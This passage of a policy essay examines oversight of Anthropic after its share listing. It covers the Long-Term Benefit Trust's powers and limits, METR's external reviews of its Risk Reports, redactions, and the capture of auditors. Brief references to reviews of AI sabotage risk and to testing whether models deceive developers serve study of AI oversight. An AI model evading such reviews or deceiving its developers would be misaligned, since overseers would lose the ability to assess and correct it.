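| A | The public and the founders, among others | The remaining 49.9% | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Full |
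| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Public investors have almost no influence over Anthropic. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Investors still bought the shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the shares sold for $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November, and that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. An investor who dislikes a costly safety decision can sell shares but can't vote out the directors responsible.

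The founders have far more votes than their investment alone would give them. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, and Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. These figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. At the offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. They care about more than money, but they could still gain from waiving a safety commitment, so they can't judge a waiver impartially.

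Most of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that.

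### Who can overrule the trust

The designers made the trust hard to change but not permanent. The trustees can agree on changes with the board or with the stockholders. If the trustees refuse, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make changes without them. Morley and his co-authors called this last route "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Anthropic planned to raise the required supermajority as the trust gained power.

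The "powerless" critique focused on this failsafe. Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajority had to be, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a few big investors could abolish the trust. Even if the investors never called a vote, trustees who knew they could lose one might avoid choosing directors the investors disliked.

A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was less pessimistic after its author had read the company's charter. Under the charter, Anthropic could not strip the trust's Class T share of its powers while the share existed, and only the trust could decide to convert it into ordinary stock. loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter in force in early October 2026, under which conversion needed the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. But loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust itself must be in the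 trust agreement, which was not public.

The listing moved much of the power to resist the trust from outside investors to insiders. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. When the decision is whether to waive a safety commitment, this is better than giving Amazon or Google a veto, since the founders wrote the original commitments and many employees joined because of them. But a trust is supposed to be most useful when the founders want something they should not have. On this reading, the founders cannot overrule the trustees without the employees, so the protection depends on employees being willing to oppose the founders.

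Employees also have a part in choosing one of the trust's four directors, known as the "designated" director, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites TechCrunch. When the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on the committee but exempt companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

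The trust's majority is weak because the trust can choose only three of the seven directors without anyone else's agreement. The founders' share elects another three. Whoever wins the seventh seat has a majority, and the trust can lose that contest.

Suppose the three founders' directors and the designated director want to weaken a safeguard, and the trustees object. The trustees could replace their other three directors and still lose the vote four to three. To win, they would also have to replace the designated director. An honest disagreement about risk is presumably not misconduct, so the committee could put the removal to the staff.

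Employees might vote alongside the trust. Some can read the company's unredacted risk assessments, which makes them better informed than almost any other electorate, but many also own shares. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board, whereas Anthropic's could do so by voting. A vote would be more orderly, but the voters would have some of the same financial reasons to side with the company.

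### What the trust can do about safety policy

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They usually influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Stokel-Walker quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires even the board to decide on a dangerous release.

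The trust's direct powers come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company must brief the trustees regularly on model training, tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses. The trustees can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for any external reviewer it selects. The company added these powers on 29 April 2026, nine weeks after it dropped its promise to pause.

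The trustees can also find that a Risk Report is "significantly redacted", meaning that its public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. They can make this finding even if the chief executive and the board disagree. If the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, the finding requires Anthropic to get an external review.

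These powers help the trustees obtain evidence, but not always in time. Anthropic must send the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to complete the review before the board and trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this. Trustees could therefore be asked to approve a report before the reviewers they approved have finished reading it. The policy gives them no deadline, so they could refuse to decide until then.

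The policy also requires Anthropic to tell the trust less than the board about broken rules. When employees report possible violations, the board receives quarterly updates and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to give the trust either. A regular briefing might cover such cases, but the trustees would have to rely on the company to raise them or know enough to ask.

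The trust's strongest power is to withhold approval from a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. People who would not profit from a waiver can therefore veto one of the most contestable reasons for granting it.

### A veto that the board can amend

The trust has no such veto over changes to the policy itself, and the board only has to consult it about them. The trust's veto comes from a rule in the policy, so the board can change that rule too.

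Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI models across the industry have become very dangerous, but wants to continue because rivals will anyway. The trustees find this argument weak and refuse to approve the Risk Report. Executives then propose an amendment that deletes the approval rule, or defines marginal risk so narrowly that the report no longer relies on it. The board hears the trustees' objections and passes the amendment, and Anthropic publishes the new text that day. The chief executive and the officer can now approve the report themselves.

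The policy doesn't forbid these steps. It sets no minimum period for consulting the trust, and no waiting period before an amendment takes effect. Countries usually make it harder to change a constitution than to pass an ordinary law, so that a majority can't remove a constitutional limit whenever it gets in the way. Anthropic's policy instead requires fewer approvals to change the rule than to use it.

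The trust's main defence is its choice of directors, because a board with a majority of trust-appointed members might refuse to take away the trust's veto. In October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, so its directors made up only three of the six serving. loops reported that under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties on the board. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could therefore have proposed an amendment and then broken a three–three tie in its favour. Even with a full board, the trustees might have to win an employee vote over the designated director before the amendment passed.

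Publicity is another defence, because Anthropic must record each change in a public changelog and most readers would understand why an amendment followed a refusal. The company has also shown no sign that it plans to use this route, since the April amendment strengthened the trust. The asymmetry may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, often on technical matters, and the trustees may not have wanted to vote on every definition. The policy could avoid that burden by requiring the trust's consent only for amendments that reduce the trust's powers or loosen the rules on marginal risk.

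Executives might also avoid the veto without amending anything. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't expressly require the trust to approve the analysis. On a strict reading, the veto covers any "decision to move forward", so the release would have to wait for an approved report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, would decide which reading to follow.

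The veto also gives executives an incentive to conclude that the absolute risk is low. It applies when Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and relies on the lower marginal risk of its own systems. If executives conclude that the absolute risk is low, they don't need that argument or the trust's approval. The old promise to pause gave staff a similar but stronger incentive not to declare a model dangerous. An external review could expose an assessment that was too favourable, so the trustees' power to request one may matter more than the veto.

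### The trustees and their record

According to Frazier, Anthropic's founders were involved in choosing the first trustees. He thought this could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. The trustees have since chosen their own replacements, and in October 2026 the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only one of the original five still serving. Another original trustee, Paul Christiano, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September.

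Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty. Lichtenberg did not list Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whom the trust had appointed earlier.

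The trustees are distinguished people, and several have held positions in which they had to resist pressure. None has made a career in AI safety research, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members would probably notice if a decision were badly run, but they might miss flaws in the design of a test for whether a model can deceive its developers.

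Anthropic also tends to present its trustees as advisers. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But Daniela Amodei welcomed him mainly for what he could teach Anthropic about AI's effects on workers and economies. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, Shah spoke of helping the company deal with governments and geopolitics. Such advice may be valuable, but people who spend most of their time helping a company may find it harder to refuse its requests.

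The trust has been slow to fill the board seats that give it power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reported that the trust was expected to choose a majority of the board by 2027. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board as one of the trust's directors in April 2026. By October the trust's directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and its fourth seat was vacant. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Like the trustees, they have more experience of running large organisations than of studying AI.

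The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, the largest waiver in the company's history, came before the trust gained most of its present safety powers. The trust had the right to be consulted but could not veto the change, and Narasimhan did not join the board until seven weeks later. The trustees may have agreed with the revision, as several outside experts did. If they objected, they did not prevent it. There is no public record of the trust blocking something that Anthropic's executives wanted, though if a private objection had changed the executives' minds, the public would not know.

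### Companies that foundations control

Anthropic's trust is unusual in the AI industry, but companies have had similar owners for more than a century. Industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that control businesses, are common in Denmark, where they control companies including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. No one owns such a foundation, and its board often chooses its own successors.

The evidence mostly doesn't support economists' earlier expectation that foundation-owned companies would perform badly because nobody in charge would gain much by running them well. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compared 113 foundation-owned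 Danish companies and found that they did better when the foundation was more separate from their management, for example because fewer people sat on both boards. On this measure, Anthropic's trust looks well designed, since no trustee is also a director of the company. OpenAI's foundation looks less well designed, since most of its directors also govern the company.

These studies support only part of the case for a trust. A long-lived, cautious company may be more likely to keep its promises, but the researchers measured finances and survival, not whether companies kept safety promises when doing so hurt the business. The companies also differ in ways other than ownership. Founders who give a business to a foundation, and managers who agree to work there, may already have been more patient than most. Research on founder control has a similar limit. Lichtenberg cites data showing that US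 technology companies with several share classes have outperformed comparable stocks in their first three years on the market, which should reassure Anthropic's investors but is little evidence about safety.

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed that such an owner, if its voting power is secure, can remove a board that disagrees with it. The foundation held about three quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk and wanted faster changes to its board than the directors would accept. In October the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair took over as the company's chair the following month. But Novo Nordisk had lost ground to a rival in the market for obesity drugs, and the foundation wanted to make it more competitive. An AI trust would have to use the same power to make its company less competitive for a while.

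The German engineering company Bosch has an arrangement closer to Anthropic's. A trust controls about 93% of the votes but almost none of the equity, while a charitable foundation owns most of the equity and has no vote. This has protected Bosch from short-term investors for decades, but it did not prevent the company from supplying engine software that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failures of supervision. Insulation from investors had not given Bosch's owners a better view of what their engineers were doing.

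A public authority also supervises Danish foundations and can remove board members who neglect their duties. A founder can't simply take the assets back. Anthropic's trust has no comparable supervisor. OpenAI's foundation answers to state attorneys general, so in this respect it is closer to the Danish model.

### How trusts score

The trustees are more independent than any other internal judge at Anthropic. They own no equity, so they gain nothing from allowing a release that would raise the company's value, and neither the chief executive nor the board appoints their successors. They are less independent when they act through the board, because the founders elect three directors and a committee that includes a founder can contest a fourth. They also depend on the company for nearly all their information.

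Expertise is the trust's weakest point, and its lack of a financial stake may make this worse. Vermeule argued about judges in general that people with something to lose have the strongest reason to learn about a decision. A Danish foundation that depends on its company's dividends has a reason to watch the company closely, whereas Anthropic's trustees must do so out of duty. They could compensate by filling the vacant seat with an AI safety researcher, hiring their own technical staff, and requesting an external review before any difficult vote.

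Four or five trustees can decide quickly on a Risk Report if they have been following the company's work. They could meet the same evening and withhold approval, which would stop a plan that depended on marginal risk until the board amended the policy. Changing the board takes much longer because the trustees have to find suitable directors, persuade them to join and perhaps wait for an employee vote. This power therefore works better for shaping the company over several years than for stopping one release.

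The trust resists some kinds of capture well. Its members don't gain from a rising share price, and Anthropic's customers can't vote them out. But a body that elects its own members can become narrower over time without anyone bribing or threatening it. Current trustees may prefer candidates who are pleasant to work with, and Anthropic's executives, who brief the trustees regularly, will probably have views on which candidates those are. One-year terms add to the danger, because trustees can remove a difficult colleague by not re-electing them. Federal Reserve governors have terms of up to 14 years, partly so that they can make unpopular decisions without worrying about reappointment. A trustee who voted against waiving a safety commitment could be off the trust within a year, and the public might never learn of the vote.

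## Independent auditors and evaluators

Trustees and directors mostly learn about dangerous models from the company they oversee. Outside auditors can examine the evidence themselves, and the best of them understand it far better than most trustees do. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published two assessments of Anthropic that drew on the company's confidential data. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. METR had no power to compel the company to act, so the episode helps show how much an auditor can achieve just by publishing.

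### Three jobs called auditing

People use the word "audit" for three different jobs. A procedural audit checks whether a developer followed its own rules. A model evaluation measures what a model can do, or how well its safeguards hold up. A case review judges whether the developer's argument for going ahead is sound.

Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if it would give little help to someone building a biological weapon. A procedural auditor checks that staff ran the promised tests before the release and that the right executive signed the approval. An evaluator gives the model laboratory problems and records how many it solves. A case reviewer asks whether a score of 60% on those problems, combined with the developer's filters, shows that the model would give little help.

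Case review comes closest to judging a waiver request, because the request is an argument for going ahead. A developer could pass a procedural audit after weakening every promise in its safety framework, as long as its board had approved each amendment. A model evaluation can establish a fact that the request depends on, but not how much risk is acceptable. A case reviewer may agree that the risk is as low as the developer claims, but usually leaves someone else to decide whether that is a good enough reason to release the developer from its promise.

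In May, METR (2026) carried out a case review of part of Anthropic's first Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the evidence was inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

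An arbiter would need a rule for such cases, in which the developer is right but has argued badly. If a waiver required an adequate argument, Anthropic would have had to revise its report and apply again. Requiring one seems better, since a developer that gets a waiver on weak evidence has less reason to collect strong evidence next time. Even without such a rule, METR's review led Anthropic to plan changes to the public report.

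### The reviews in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for a procedural audit and a case review.

| | Procedural compliance review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | About once a year | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |
| Who picks the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the trust's approval, after consulting the board |
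| What the reviewer judges | Whether Anthropic kept to the policy's main procedures | Whether the evidence is sufficient, the reasoning strong and the redactions reasonable |
| Publication | Not required | Anthropic asks for a public report, though a review the trust requests may be private |
| Effect of a bad result | None specified | None specified |

The policy doesn't require outsiders to test models. A Risk Report must include test results, but outside parties contribute to them only "as appropriate".

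Anthropic sets stricter standards for the external reviewers of Risk Reports than for the procedural reviewer. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers see almost the whole report, because Anthropic may withhold material from them only for legal reasons. They may also publish complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they keep its secrets.

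These are good terms for a review, but Anthropic largely controls whether one is required, because it decides whether a model counts as "highly capable". Williams and Freund criticised this trigger as narrow when the company introduced it in February. They suggested that Anthropic commit to working with outside review organisations, which would give people a reason to set up such organisations.

Anthropic has invited reviews that its policy did not require. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that two earlier models were very unlikely to sabotage human efforts in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March. METR saw an unredacted version both times, but acknowledged after the first review that its methods would not have withstood a developer that was trying to game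 them. Voluntary reviews therefore work best with companies that want an honest answer, but an arbiter also has to judge companies that don't.

### METR's assessments of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

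According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw more than it had expected to. It received scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them, so it could follow progress that was not yet public. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covered only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. It was also very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

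The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

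A reader cannot tell from these numbers whether Anthropic had met its threshold, which requires progress at double the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which is below the threshold. If the pace had tripled, the same calculation gives about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4), which is above it. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the confidential version.

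Some of the evidence that might settle the matter is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It reported Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could reveal where a finding depended on hidden evidence. It still thought that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

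Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because they protected commercially sensitive details. This defence is partly reasonable, since a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous in a rival's hands, and an arbiter who published it might do more harm than a bad waiver would. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's competitive position, and only people inside the arrangement can tell which purpose a given redaction serves.

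Anthropic also dropped one planned part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR was going to check how the company divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. When an auditor works by invitation, the company can remove a question from the audit as well as withhold evidence. An arbiter would need this kind of check to enforce a promise like OpenAI's to reserve 20% of its computing power for safety.

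METR published a second assessment the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but the report also contained the line "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

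The public wording was a defensible summary of a central estimate, but it left out how close Anthropic thought the result might be. A procedural auditor would have had no reason to object, since the company wrote, approved and published its report as the policy requires. METR could see the problem because it had both versions and was judging the argument. This kind of check is one of the most useful things an auditor can do for waivers, because a developer's private doubts about its own case are strong evidence that other outsiders seldom see.

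### The announcement of 10 November

At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessments on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

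The order of events suggests that METR influenced Anthropic, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic already thought it was close, McCandlish's own views were similar to METR's, and the company may have been about to announce the change anyway. It was also nine days from selling shares to the public, and once METR had published, "may imminently meet" would have looked like a risky phrase to use in a prospectus. If METR did make a difference, securities law was probably part of the reason.

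An auditor that can only publish depends on readers who have some power to act on its findings. Investors had that power over the prospectus, but nobody outside Anthropic had it over the models. The announcement did not trigger a halt, and METR did not recommend one. If METR had found that Anthropic was relaxing a vital safeguard on bad evidence, it could have published that finding, but the company could still have gone ahead while people argued about it.

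METR's verdict on the models of 15 July also appeared late, 113 days after that date. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress while outsiders waited as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

The lack of a veto has advantages. METR could publish an estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 because nobody had to shut anything down because of it. An auditor with a veto would face pressure to give a firm yes or no, and the company would have more reason to contest every figure. Developers may also share more with an auditor who can't stop them. Karnofsky similarly argued that Anthropic's own staff judged risk more candidly once a high estimate no longer triggered a pause. These are good reasons to separate the person who finds the facts from the person who grants or refuses the waiver, but much weaker reasons to have nobody decide on the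 waiver.

The announcement leaves open whether Anthropic must already have auditors review its redacted reports. Anthropic has now met the threshold because of models it expects to build, so it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable and that this duty hasn't begun. The Responsible Scaling Officer could settle the question by announcing that the next report will get a full review.

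### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also learn from the developer's employees, who know which tests went badly and which documents to ask for. An auditor who can't talk to them freely may never find the weak part of a safety case. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how easily auditors can lose this source of information.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that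 talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI considers the evidence sensitive. The company may have a fair case. Staff who deal with an evaluator still have to protect secrets, and METR's work at Anthropic depended on both sides respecting limits on what METR could publish. But OpenAI employees could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs for talking to an outside evaluator, even if the company never meant to suggest this. Some will say less from now on, and an evaluator can't measure what they leave out.

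The law gives little protection to employees who talk to outside auditors. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't mention private evaluators. A developer that wants credible audits could fill this gap by listing in writing what staff may tell an auditor and agreeing that someone outside management will hear any complaint that an employee disclosed too much. Otherwise, the company that wants to abandon a safety commitment also decides which of its employees' conversations with auditors were improper.

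### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, though "partner" could describe many different arrangements.

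Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and desks. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reported that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its risk analysis, but it can require some redactions.

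Embedding an evaluator in the developer's company solves part of the timing problem, because the evaluator can notice a planned waiver before executives approve it and doesn't need weeks to learn how the company works. The developer would also find it harder to show only flattering evidence to someone who can search its systems.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought that accounting rules on independence would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. METR's November assessment gives this concern some slight support, because one member of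 the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR followed good practice by disclosing this and having a colleague check that person's work, but the job offer also shows how small the field is.

Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, so the comparison makes the AI version look stronger than it is. Legal powers do not prevent regulatory capture either. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study its own supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks. People who share an office with a company's staff every day may start to feel that refusing the company something is disloyal.

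Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees and may meet these criteria. But in December 2025 it announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Because it earns money when more companies use Claude, it is an odd choice to judge whether a new Claude model is safe to release.

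### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on captured auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what would happen if plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

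A two-year experiment run with the regulator covered 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians made back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

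Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. This held when the researchers compared the same auditing firms' work under both systems, so the firms had already known how to measure pollution. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which is like moving from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

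Two features of the experiment limit what AI developers can learn from it. First, the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from central payment or back-checks. Second, accurate reports reduced pollution because they went to the Gujarat regulator, which could shut down a plant that broke the limits. METR's reports go to the public, which has much less power over Anthropic.

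AI evidence is also harder to check. A second evaluator can rerun a test on a model, just as a technician can put a second probe in the same chimney. But two honest reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is "strong", so a back-check on a case review can expose carelessness more easily than bias. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the danger. Cotra wanted evaluators to publish as much evidence as they could, partly so that other scientists could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The redactions in November kept much of that evidence from being published.

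Older industries have had the same problem with payment on a much larger scale. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and both firms collapsed within two years. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they graded, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, though bad models and a falling housing market caused some of those downgrades.

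### Licences for auditors, and who would pay

Several proposals would give AI auditors official status. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Governments would withdraw the licence of any regulator that let its clients fall short of those outcomes.

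*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by a government-authorised private body would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a similar exchange. An auditor that could withdraw certification would have more power than one that could only publish its findings, because losing the certificate would expose the developer to legal claims. But the certificate would also be more valuable to developers, who would look for the body that granted it on the easiest terms.

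Brundage and colleagues focus on the quality of the audit and describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited examination, and the highest is continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The overseeing body they propose could specify which level a given decision needs. A waiver for a model near a catastrophic threshold would presumably need one of the higher levels, which no auditor can yet provide.

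These measures don't remove the danger if a developer can still pick its auditor and pay it directly. After Enron, the United States created a public board to inspect company auditors and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Developers could instead pay a levy into a central fund, and the overseeing body could assign auditors and set their fees, as in the Gujarat design. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the fund would have $100 million, which is small compared with the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales.

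Auditing is limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by a shortage of money. Assigning auditors at random works poorly when only two or three organisations can do the job, and worse if someone at one of them has just refused a job offer from the company being audited. The overseeing body could begin with a simpler rule that no developer may choose its own reviewer for a waiver request and no organisation may review the same developer more than a few times in a row.

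### How auditors score

A nonprofit evaluator that owns no shares in a developer and takes no fee from it is more independent than the developer's board, and has no duty to the company. But it still needs developers' cooperation. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has used access and free computing from these companies in its evaluations and research. In November it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. That risk can discourage an auditor from criticising a developer even if the developer never makes a threat.

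Auditors' greatest strength is their expertise, at least on technical questions. METR found errors in Anthropic's reasoning that directors and trustees would probably have missed, and it can compare several developers in a way that no developer can. But two and a half people can't examine everything that thousands of employees do, and knowledge of AI doesn't make someone an authority on how much danger the public should accept. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes.

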